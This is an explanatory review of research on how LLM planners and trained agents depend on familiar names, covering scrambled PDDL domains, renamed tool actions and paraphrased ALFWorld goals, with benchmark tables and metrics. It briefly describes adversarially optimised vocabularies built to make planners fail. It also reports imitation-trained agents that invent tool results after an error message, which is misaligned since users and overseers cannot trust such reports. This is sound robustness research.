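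Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked the plan. In the scrambled condition, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations. Corrêa and colleagues published the study in November 2025 and updated it in 2026 with newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

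The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360. The relative drop is the number of tasks lost divided by the number solved with the original names. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are classical planners, each limited to 30 minutes per task.

| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Percentage-point drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 13% |
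| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 | 0% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 | 0% |

With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. The percentage-point drop alone would be misleading. GPT-4.1 lost only 5.6 points, not much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its score fell from 5.6% to zero.

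Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks is based on one attempt at each task. It solved fewer tasks in seven domains but four more in Transport, a delivery domain. Differences of a few tasks in one domain may therefore be chance, although the overall drop is consistent across models.

The score also doesn't show that models reason for longer without familiar names, even when they still solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the scrambled tasks, in some cases reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from running out of tokens. Earlier, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld problems, 83 seconds with misleading names and 111 seconds with random strings.

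### Does failure mean pattern matching?

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning, "which should be robust to name change". The argument is somewhat persuasive because the rules are the same in both versions, so a solver that works only from the rules should do equally well on both.

But scrambling the names also adds a second task. A person or a language model has to keep track of what "province" means while working out the plan, and might be able to do either alone but not both together. A mathematician who makes more mistakes after someone swaps the plus and minus signs may still understand arithmetic. On this view, a drop in performance after scrambling measures how much the original names helped, but does not show how the solver worked out its plans when it had them.

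GPT-4 did poorly on scrambled problems even when it was told what the new names meant. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam and colleagues put a full dictionary in the prompt, explaining for instance that "harmony" means an empty hand. They reasoned that a model able to combine translation with planning should then score nearly as well as it does on ordinary problems. GPT-4 scored only 10%, so it could not combine the two, however it was solving the ordinary problems.

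Partial losses are harder to explain as pattern matching alone. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and relation names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. With only 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals for no names replaced (52 to 80%) and all names replaced (26 to 55%) overlap slightly. The problems were also easy. In the pool of 126 they came from, the median solution took four steps, and in 15 problems the goal already held at the start. Even so, the model seems to have gradually lost the help that meaningful names gave it, rather than lost its only method.

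Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested the two-task explanation more directly. They replaced the original names with random English words, deceptive names chosen by a small language model, or names chosen by the same model after they had trained it to make planners fail. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem was still solvable. On a task that requires picking up a key and unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the original names, 73% with random words, 63% with deceptive names and 14% with names from the trained model. Because the last set was chosen to cause failure, the 14% figure is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary unfamiliar names.

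Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 only to translate each optimised name. On a simple navigation task, it recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies that had made it fail, and it planned well once the problem was rewritten in its own translations. The model had access to the meanings but did not use them well when it had to plan at the same time. GPT-4, by contrast, did poorly even with a dictionary.

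Another of their results suggests that the failure can occur before the search for a plan begins. In a system called LLMFP, the language model only translates the problem into code, and a formal solver finds the plan. With DeepSeek-R1 as the translator, success on the key-and-door task fell from 98% to 3% under the optimised names. Names don't affect the solver, so the model must have misread the problem or encoded it wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 did better with feedback, still succeeding 53% of the time when it acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action.

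Neither misleading nor meaningless names are consistently harder for models. On Blocksworld, o4-mini scored 72% with misleading names and 44% with random English words, but on the navigation task it scored 77% and 94%, respectively. *EvoPlan* (2026) found misleading words harder than gibberish for Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning also grew longer. A test that uses only one kind of scrambling can therefore overstate or understate how much a model depends on names.

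One could also object to the scrambling itself, because an assistant that works in plain English may never meet scrambled names. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes planning problems in English and keeps the exact action names of the formal versions. Testing with the original names is reasonable for an assistant that will always work with sensible names. It is less reasonable if the assistant will meet a company's internal codes, or if the tester wants to know whether it follows the stated rules when they differ from what the names suggest.

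### When the model sees through the disguise

A model may also score well on scrambled tasks because it recognises the puzzle. Scrambling is only a partial Clever Hans control, since it hides the names but leaves the puzzle's structure. A model that has read about Sokoban may recognise it from rules about pushing things around a grid, and then use strategies it already knows.

Corrêa and colleagues searched Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the scrambled domains. It consistently identified four of them: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile, in which robots paint a floor. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It lost seven tasks in each group, but should have lost many more in the second if its success depended on recognition.

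| Model | Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport, Floortile | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 to 97 (−7%) | 141 to 134 (−5%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 to 43 (−41%) | 132 to 109 (−17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 to 12 (−76%) | 107 to 81 (−24%) |

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recall of known domains cannot fully explain the result, and the 134 tasks in the right-hand column support this. But the other two models lost a much larger share of their tasks in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised, so scrambling seems to do more damage there. Gemini's small loss in those domains may mean that recognition made up for some of the damage, or Gemini may be better at handling unfamiliar names everywhere. Written reasoning cannot show which explanation is right, because a model might use what it knows about a domain without naming it.

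Recognising a disguised puzzle takes some skill, because the model must read the rules well enough to see which puzzle they match. But to test whether a model can plan from rules alone, an experimenter would need new rules as well as new names.

Models released since Gemini 3.1 Pro are stronger planners, at least on some puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote complete solutions without tools or feedback, and all three scored 100% for correct execution. Those scores do not measure how much the models depend on names. Measuring that would require running them again on the same boards with scrambled vocabulary and counting how much extra reasoning they needed.

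## Tool-using agents whose actions are renamed

An agent that uses tools can discover during a task that an action has been renamed, unlike a model that writes its complete plan in advance, because the environment returns a response to every action. If a simulated shop has replaced "click" with "press", the first "click" produces an error message, and the agent can use "press" for the rest of the task. In 2026, Gu and colleagues tested whether agents make that switch. Many agents trained on recordings of other agents' work did not, even when the error message specified which word to use.

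### Training on recorded runs

Developers call such a recording a *trajectory*. To produce one, they let a strong model attempt a task and save everything it read and did. They then train a smaller model to reproduce the strong model's actions, often after discarding the failed runs. At each step the smaller model reads the history *h* of the run so far, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

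*L* = −log π(*a* | *h*)

where π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the smaller model gives to *a*, the action that the strong model took next. Suppose the strong model clicked on the size "xx-large". The loss falls if the smaller model works out which size the customer wants. It also falls if the smaller model learns that the next word is nearly always "click", regardless of which actions the prompt lists.

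Benchmarks often test the trained model in the same environments with the same action names, so both lessons raise its score. To separate them, Gu and colleagues use PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which replaces each action's name with a synonym or a meaningless symbol but keeps its description. Software puts the new names into everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back before they reach the environment, so the tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same.

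Several reviewers checked that each synonym made the action neither easier nor harder to understand. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items, "get", "inventory" and "craft" become "take", "bag" and "make", or z1, z2 and z3. The old names stop working, so an agent cannot succeed by using them.

The study covers sixteen environments, six from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from another benchmark, AgentGym. WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated house, appear in both. PIPE does not always rename the actions themselves. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, it renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which mark the two parts of each reply.

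On AgentBench, the trained agents include AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on trajectories from that benchmark, while the untrained agents are commercial OpenAI models. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the underlying models rather than the training. The AgentGym comparison avoids this problem because Gu and colleagues tested four open models (two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma3) before and after training each one on AgentGym's trajectories.

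### Scores with the new names

The table shows four different patterns. SciWorld is a text simulation of science experiments. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no trajectory training in the study | WebShop (AgentBench) | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| AgentLM-14b, trained | WebShop (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| Gemma3-4b, before training | SciWorld | 48.33 | 41.85 | 41.71 |
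| Gemma3-4b, after training | SciWorld | 82.23 | 52.99 | 51.17 |
| Qwen3-8b, before training | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8b, after training | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14b, before training | WebShop (AgentGym) | 9.61 | 9.39 | 9.73 |
| Qwen3-14b, after training | WebShop (AgentGym) | 88.88 | 83.97 | 81.82 |

AgentLM-14b lost more than 90% of its WebShop score when the actions were renamed. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the new names, so the renaming had not made the environment unusable.

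Gemma3-4b's result on SciWorld is less extreme. With the original names, the trained model scored 33.9 points higher than the untrained one. The difference fell to 11.1 points with synonyms and 9.5 with symbols, so roughly 30% of the benefit remained after renaming. Training had taught the model something about the experiments, but most of the improvement depended on the names.

On ALFWorld, training improved all four models' scores when the actions kept their original names. When symbols replaced the names, all four trained models did worse than their untrained versions. Training also lowered Qwen3-8b's score on the other edited version.

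Qwen3-14b, however, kept nearly everything it had learned about WebShop, so trajectory fine-tuning does not always produce this dependence. Part of the reason may be that AgentGym's training data contains 3,930 shopping trajectories and AgentBench's only 351, but the underlying models also differ.

### Calls to names that no longer exist

Gu and colleagues also looked at what the failing agents did. One agent had to find a men's dress shirt in a shop that accepted only the actions "find" and "press". It tried to click on an option called "delft" and got a message that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press". It then tried to click on "xx-large". Another agent, looking for a CD in ALFWorld, wrote "go to desk 1" and got the message "Invalid Action: go to. Use navigate to instead". It then wrote "go to drawer 1".

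These agents were still choosing shirt options and searching furniture, so literal anchoring describes their behaviour better than instruction neglect. They seem to have kept track of the task but failed to switch to the new action names.

Gu and colleagues measured how common this was by counting the calls to old names. The table gives the average number per task for Gemma3-4b.

| Environment | Before training: synonyms | Before training: symbols | After training: synonyms | After training: symbols |
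|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 0.15 | 0.01 | 13.22 | 14.27 |
| ALFWorld | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.51 | 2.08 |
| WebShop | 0.43 | 0.00 | 4.02 | 0.09 |
| SQL queries | 6.91 | 1.64 | 0.41 | 1.34 |

The larger models made fewer such calls, but trained Qwen3-14b still averaged 3.90 per SciWorld task with synonyms and 5.31 with symbols.

In the SQL row, by contrast, PIPE changes the word "sql" that opens a block of database code, a common convention in ordinary programming text. Gemma3-4b probably learned to write it long before its training as an agent. An old-name call therefore shows that an agent has a habit, but not which stage of training produced it.

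The WebShop results suggest that synonyms can cause more trouble than symbols. The trained Gemma3-4b used old names about four times per task when "click" was renamed "press", but almost never when it was renamed z2. It scored 50.57 with synonyms and 74.95 with symbols. The model may be more likely to revert to "click" when the new name is close to it in meaning.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, offer an explanation for why error messages do not correct the habit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about places and simple calculations, once by imitating recorded trajectories and once by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and is rewarded for a correct answer. When a tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming its replacement, the imitation-trained agent often treated the message as a success and invented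 a result, while the reinforcement-trained agent switched to the new tool. Lv and colleagues suggest that clean trajectories, in which every reply confirms the previous action, teach a model to carry on regardless of the reply.

### Interface Reliance

In the tests so far, the old names no longer work. Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both do. They listed every action under its old name and its synonym, told the agent that the two were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. For *K* tasks, Interface Reliance (IR) is

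IR = exp[ (1/*K*) Σ log( (*old*ₖ + α) / (*new*ₖ + α) ) ]

where *old*ₖ and *new*ₖ are the numbers of calls under each name in task *k*, and the sum runs over all the tasks. The smoothing constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. The formula gives the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a value of 3 means that the agent used the old names about three times as often as the new ones in a typical task.

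Suppose an agent makes 9 old-name calls and no new-name calls in one task, and 4 of each in another. With α = 1, the ratios are 10/1 = 10 and 5/5 = 1. Their geometric mean is the square root of 10, or about 3.16.

Ordinary averages can mislead here because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so many tasks have an extreme ratio. If an agent made 9 old-name calls in one task and 9 new-name calls in the next, the ratios would be 10 and 0.1. Their ordinary average of 5.05 would suggest a strong preference for the old names, whereas their geometric mean is 1.

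IR depends on the choice of α. In the example, IR would be 4.36 with α = 0.5 and 2.35 with α = 2. The highest IR in the study, for a trained AgentLM model, falls from 29.81 to 8.34 between the same two settings. IR is therefore better for comparing agents at a single value of α than for stating how many times more often an agent uses the old names.

The order in which the prompt lists the names also matters. If the old name always came first, a model that simply chose the first name it read would appear to depend on the training vocabulary. Gu and colleagues therefore run every test twice, once with the old names first and once with the synonyms first, and combine the results so that a simple preference for the first name cancels out. They describe two ways of combining them, which can give different results. Suppose an agent made 9 old-name calls and no new-name calls in one order, and 4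 of each in the other. With one added to each count, averaging the counts first gives an old-to-new ratio of 7.5/3 = 2.5, while averaging the logarithms of the two ratios and converting back gives 3.16.

On SciWorld, training raised IR from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4b and from 0.79 to 3.94 for Qwen3-14b. On ALFWorld in AgentGym, it raised Gemma3-4b's IR from 0.99 to 4.37. The highest value with α = 1 was 15.50, for AgentLM-14b (listed as AgentLM-13b in the study's IR tables) on AgentBench's ALFWorld. But the names tested there are the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", so the figure measures attachment to a reply format, not to words for household actions.

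### When the measures disagree

AgentLM's scores on WebShop collapse after renaming, yet its IR there is 1.00 for the 13b model and 0.93 for the 70b model. Gu and colleagues read values near 1 as a weak preference between the names. But an agent that always used the first name on the list would also get a value of 1 once the two orders were combined. So would an agent that made no valid calls, because every task would then contribute (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. Or AgentLM may work normally as long as the familiar words appear somewhere in the prompt, whichever name it then uses. The raw numbers of calls and the score when both names are available would help distinguish these cases.

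The collapse seems to be more than an accident of one experiment. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) renamed WebShop's two actions to "find" and "press", and AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. But the same model scored 75.7 when a translation layer gave the actions neutral names like "function_01", whereas in PIPE the symbols z1 and z2 had reduced its score from 55.2 to 2.4. An agent that only needed to see the word "click" should have failed with both kinds of neutral name. The two studies rewrite the prompt and translate the calls differently, and these details may matter as much as the names.

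GPT-5-mini had no trajectory training in the study, but its scores also fell when actions were renamed. On AgentBench's WebShop, it scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with symbols. On AgentGym's WebShop, it fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. OpenAI may have trained it on similar shopping tasks, but attachment to the old names cannot explain the drop on AgentGym, where the model never called an action by its old name. The new names may have made the task harder for this model or disrupted the format of its replies.

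A fall in score therefore shows that an edit affected the agent, but not how. Counting calls to the old names identifies one cause, but it misses an agent that gives up or writes something the environment cannot parse. The count also tends to be higher in long tasks, where the agent has more chances to repeat a mistake. IR detects a preference, which does not necessarily mean dependence. For example, a person who always says "click" can still follow an instruction to press something.

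In several environments, renaming made little difference. Trained agents never used an old name in the maze or in the word-guessing game Wordle. Gu and colleagues propose that agents learn what actions mean when they have few actions to learn and many examples of each. The SQL environment has 3,000 training trajectories for a single action, whereas SciWorld has 2,120 for 26 actions. This explanation fits many of the results, but not all of them. Trained agents almost never used old names on a set of weather questions with 19 actions and only 311 trajectories, and the largest collapse occurred in AgentBench's WebShop, which has two actions.

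Some of these environments were unlikely to show an effect of renaming. The maze and Wordle have only 25 test tasks each, so a single task changes the score by four percentage points. The trained Gemma3-4b solved none of the Wordle tasks with the original names, so renaming could not lower its score.

PIPE makes only edits that preserve the goal. WebShop customers ask for different products, so an agent that ignored their requests would do badly from the start, but a stable score shows little about whether an agent would notice that a tool had changed. Lv and colleagues tested this by changing what a tool does while keeping its name. A tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new factor. The imitation-trained agent was more likely than the reinforcement-trained one to use the factor from training.

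### Reliance during training

Developers usually watch the score on the original environment to decide when to stop training. To see what that score does not measure, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each of eight passes through the data.

In the database environment, the score with the original names rose at first, while the scores with new names fell and IR increased. The model was becoming more dependent on the benchmark's wording as its original score improved. With further training, the scores with new names recovered and IR declined somewhat. A developer who stopped early because the original score looked good could have chosen one of the versions that depended more on the original wording.

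The recovery was weaker in an environment that uses operating-system commands. It did not happen on SciWorld, where both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B stayed well below their original scores through all eight training passes when the names changed. The before-and-after comparison on AgentGym used only one pass, so longer training might have reduced the losses in some environments, but probably not on SciWorld.

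### Proposed remedies

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, trace part of the problem to the rigid format of trajectories, in which every step has the same labels and punctuation. In their training runs, the model learned this format long before it learned the reasoning. The loss on the formatted parts quickly fell to 0.04, while the loss on the content stayed at 0.54. They rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversations, kept a small share of formatted examples, and added examples in which the model should not call a tool. On one test of tool use, the conversational data raised the score from 61.8 to 64.9.

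Gu and colleagues found the resulting model, Agent-FLAN, less sensitive to renaming than AgentLM in several environments. In some of them, though, its score had little room to fall, since it started at 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on questions about a knowledge graph. On WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols.

Agent-FLAN had also proved fragile in an earlier test. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) retrained Agent-FLAN on Llama 3 and tested it in ALFWorld with small changes to the actions. Their own agent, AgentRefine, learned from thousands of invented environments in which a strong model makes mistakes, receives feedback and corrects them. It was trained to produce only the correct actions, including the corrections. The table gives success rates in per cent.

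| Change to the actions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| Clean, heat or cool an object "using" an appliance instead of "with" it | 23.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "Move to" instead of "go to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "From" the place "take" the object, instead of the reverse order | 17.9 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and its number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

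Agent-FLAN lost about two thirds of its successes when "with" was replaced by "using", while AgentRefine stayed within ten points of its original score across all the rewordings. But only Agent-FLAN had been trained on ALFWorld, so AgentRefine had no ALFWorld wording to overfit to. A fairer test would rename actions in the environments AgentRefine was trained on.

AgentRefine's robustness to the four changes seems to depend more on the number and variety of its training environments than on the corrections in its training data. In a smaller experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a version on 8,000 examples without any mistakes or corrections, and it handled the changes about as well as the version trained with them. Halving the amount of data did more harm than removing the corrections. The corrections did, however, help on unfamiliar tasks.

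A more direct remedy is to change the names during training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) borrows the idea from robotics, where developers vary friction, lighting and other conditions in a simulator so that the real world looks like one more variation. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of their training trajectories, adding synonyms for tool names, error messages followed by a recovery, and failures after which the agent should stop. Their hardest test of this kind kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. Training with all these changes reduced the agent's loss of accuracy on that test from 50.4 percentage points to 4.1. Training with only the changes to names and descriptions reduced it to 14.9.

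Reinforcement learning helped in the experiments of Lv and colleagues, but it is not a sufficient remedy. As long as tool names stay the same, an agent that picks tools by their familiar names gets the same reward as one that reads the descriptions. Tajdini and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way, and its accuracy on the original tools rose from 63.7% to 73.3%. But the gap between that accuracy and its average on altered tools widened from 29.8 to 32.7 percentage points, partly because some alterations gave the familiar name to a slower or more expensive tool.

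Their own method compares the model's choices under different names. It first replaces every tool name with a neutral one, then makes a second copy of the task with different neutral names. If *q*(*a*) is the probability of choosing tool *a* in the first copy and *p*(*a*) the probability of choosing the equivalent tool in the second, training adds a penalty proportional to

*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) log( *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) )

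The penalty is zero if the probabilities match. If the model gives a weather tool and a map tool probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the first copy but 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, *D* is about 0.51. After this training, AgentLM-7B scored 76.0 on WebShop with "find" and "press", up from 5.5. When Tajdini and colleagues instead gave each action a name that suggested the other one, the score was zero before and after training. The model still followed a misleading name over the description, so the researchers keep the translation layer after training to hide the real names.

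A model rewarded for making the same choice under every set of names may learn to call no tool at all, since that is also consistent. In one comparison on 30,012 altered tasks, the agent trained with the penalty made no call on 388 more tasks than the agent trained without it. The method partly guards against this by adding an inferior duplicate of each tool, such as one marked as deprecated, so that the model has to notice differences in the descriptions. Without the duplicates, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the cheaper or faster tool on request fell from 53.6% to 48.1%.

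None of these remedies was tried on the leading commercial agents of late 2026. The trained models in the studies had at most 70 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion.

An agent can also come to rely on old names after training. *Experience Rot* (2026) examines agents that save their successful tool calls and reuse them later. The experimenters then changed a detail of the tool, such as a field's name, without announcing it. Agents received the updated definition with their next request, but those with saved experience still failed most tasks, while those new to the task mostly succeeded. In these cases the outdated name came from the agent's own records, and retraining the model on varied names would not change those records.

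## Household agents given paraphrased goals

Renaming an action changes the environment's vocabulary, whereas a user who talks to a household agent varies the wording of the request. Kim and colleagues tested paraphrased requests in detail in ALFWorld, the simulated house in which renamed actions caused problems for several trained agents. They reworded only the goal, without changing the house or its actions.

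### How agents learn to work in ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides text versions of simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. It has six kinds of task: putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning it, after heating it or after cooling it, putting two of the same object somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent reads a list of the furniture at the start, but it has to go to a table to see what is on it and open a drawer to see what is inside.

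In one run, the instruction is "put some book on sidetable". The room contains a bed, a dining table, four drawers, a bin and two side tables. The agent goes to the dining table and reads a list of the objects there, which includes "book 3" along with mugs, CDs and pens. It picks "take book 3 from diningtable 1" from a list of permitted actions and can then carry the book to a side table.

A program writes the instructions by filling in twelve templates, two for each kind of task, with the house's own labels. The noun in the instruction therefore always matches the object's label.

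Many recent ALFWorld agents learn by reinforcement learning. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced one such method, GiGPO. The model makes eight attempts at the same task from the same starting point. In the simplest version, an attempt has a reward *R* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its advantage is

*A* = *R* − mean(*R*)

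If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. GiGPO also compares individual actions when several attempts pass through the same situation. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on ALFWorld from 14.8% to 90.8%. Feng and colleagues also prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, and it scored 60.3%.

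As with tool names that never change, the agent gets the same reward whether it works out what a book is or just searches for the label "book".

Shridhar and colleagues had already tested their own agent on other wordings. The agent learned from the templates and then worked from camera images in the visual version of the house. When it was given goals written by people, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates do not contain, its success rate fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. People vary verbs, nouns and sentence structure all at once, so this test could not show which change caused the drop.

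### Twenty-nine ways to ask

Kim and colleagues built ALFWorld-Para to separate these changes, using a scheme adapted from LIBERO-Para, a paraphrase test for robots. They reworded the action and the objects independently in 226 instructions for rooms that also occur in training.

| What changes | Kind of paraphrase | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | put a book in sidetable |
| Action | Added word | directly put a book in the sidetable |
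| Action | Synonym | set a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Two linked commands | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Subordinate clause | having found a book, put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Statement of need | I want a book inside the sidetable |
| Action | Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Action | Asking permission | may I get a book moved into the sidetable? |
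| Action | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Action | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
| Objects | Added word | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Objects | Synonym | put a novel in the end table |

Pairing each of the nine action paraphrases with each of the two object paraphrases gives 18 mixed types, such as a hint that mentions a novel. That makes 29 types in total, and 226 × 29 = 6,554 instructions.

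A language model wrote the paraphrases and a second prompt filtered them. Three people then checked 328 of them, and 319 (97.3%) kept the original meaning. The nine failures all came from replaced words, including "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg. Kim and colleagues kept these rare words on purpose. Only about a third of the paraphrases contain object synonyms, so the error rate among those could be around 8%, which is still far too low to explain the results.

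Some of the "synonyms" are narrower terms. For example, the generating model could replace "apple" with "gala" or a wine bottle with "merlot". These edits preserve the goal in this house, but an agent that has explored only half the room does not yet have enough information to confirm that.

### Synonyms for objects do most of the damage

Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original successes. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The first two models received only a prompt, while the others are Qwen2.5 models trained in ALFWorld with the reinforcement-learning methods PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA. *StraTA* (2026) describes the last method, in which the agent writes a short strategy at the start of each run and then follows it. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last three columns divide the paraphrases by what happened to the object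 names, and all three include reworded actions.

| Agent | Original | All paraphrases | Relative drop | Object names kept | Word added | Object synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 80.7 | 63.8 | 21 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1 | 60.1 | 27 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| PPO-7B | 86.0 | 49.8 | 42 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO-7B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 33 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
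| GiGPO-7B | 95.8 | 61.8 | 35 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| StraTA-7B | 92.1 | 62.5 | 32 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| PPO-1.5B | 56.5 | 27.1 | 52 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 2.9 |
| StraTA-1.5B | 91.6 | 53.2 | 42 | 84.4 | 71.3 | 7.0 |

When the instructions were paraphrased, GiGPO-7B fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, and its lead over Qwen3-14B, a model twice its size, shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7. The 1.7 points are an average: GiGPO-7B led by 11.7 points when the paraphrase kept the object names but trailed by 19.6 when it replaced them with synonyms. Paraphrasing also changed which training method scored higher. PPO-7B led GRPO-7B by 10.2 points on the original instructions but trailed it slightly on the paraphrases.

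Object synonyms appear in 10 of the 29 types but account for about 85% of GiGPO-7B's lost successes. The overall drop therefore depends on how many synonyms the benchmark contains. It would be smaller for users who rarely use synonyms and much larger for users who never use the house's own labels.

Changes to the action mattered less. Questions and hints lowered success the most, perhaps because the agent has to infer that the speaker wants something done. The other seven kinds had little effect.

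Literal anchoring fits this pattern better than instruction neglect, because the instructions ask for many different objects and an agent that ignored them would not have scored 95.8%.

The same weakness appeared in ScienceWorld (called SciWorld in the renaming tests), where Kim and colleagues paraphrased 82 instructions. Four trained 7B models averaged 50.9 points out of 100 on the original instructions and between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the action wording changed. They averaged 29.9 when synonyms replaced the object names. Rephrasing instructions as questions or hints was not especially harmful in ScienceWorld, probably because those instructions have several steps and the paraphrase changed only one of them.

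### Knowing the word and taking the object

Kim and colleagues tested whether training on twelve templates had removed the models' ability to identify, for example, a novel as a book. They asked each model to match all 111 replacement names in the benchmark to the house's labels. Every question listed all 82 labels, so a random guess would be right 1.2% of the time. They asked each question in five forms, one of which told the model that it was a household robot and had to pick the object up.

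The 7B models chose the right label nearly 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning had barely changed that rate. The names they missed under all five forms were mostly obscure, such as "range eye" for a stove burner. The 1.5B models scored about 50%, so missing knowledge could be a larger part of their problem.

An instruction usually names an object and its destination. If a model matched each name correctly 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both right in 64% of instructions. This is only a rough benchmark, but GiGPO-7B's 12.1% is far below it.

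The agents might also have failed because they never found the object. Kim and colleagues therefore counted the steps at which the target was in view and the agent had not yet taken it, and calculated how often the agent took it:

taken rate = (steps at which the agent takes the target) / (steps at which it could)

Trained agents took the target at more than 90% of these opportunities when the instruction used the target's original name, but at only 20 to 56% when the instruction used a synonym. Some of the trained 7B agents did worse with synonyms than the same model did before training (41.3%).

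The taken rate is calculated over the steps at which the agent sees the object, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the agent took the object in a fifth of the runs. If the agent takes the book immediately in one run, and in another sees it at nine steps without ever taking it, the taken rate is 1 in 10, although the agent took the book in half of the runs. The rate also leaves out destinations. An agent that picks up the "novel" may still fail to recognise the "end table", which may be one reason why success rates with synonyms are even lower than taken rates.

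### Is it reasonable to keep looking?

The matching test showed the models every label in the house, while an agent in the middle of a run has seen only some of them. If the user wants a novel and the agent sees "book 3" on the table, there could still be something labelled "novel" in a closed drawer, so leaving the book alone might be sensible caution.

Caution about replacing words in an instruction has some value. Kim and colleagues tested a simple program called Greedy, which at every step replaces each noun in the instruction with the most similar label seen so far. It raised GiGPO-7B's success with synonyms from 12.1% to 41.9%, but lowered its success with the original object names from 89.2% to 62.5%. When the user asks for a book and the agent hasn't seen one yet, Greedy sends the agent after a different object.

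Accepting only an exact match was also the right policy throughout training, because every object had the label used in the instruction. The agents may have learned this policy from the templates. If so, their behaviour, though reasonable in the training houses, is a fault in a house where people use their own words.

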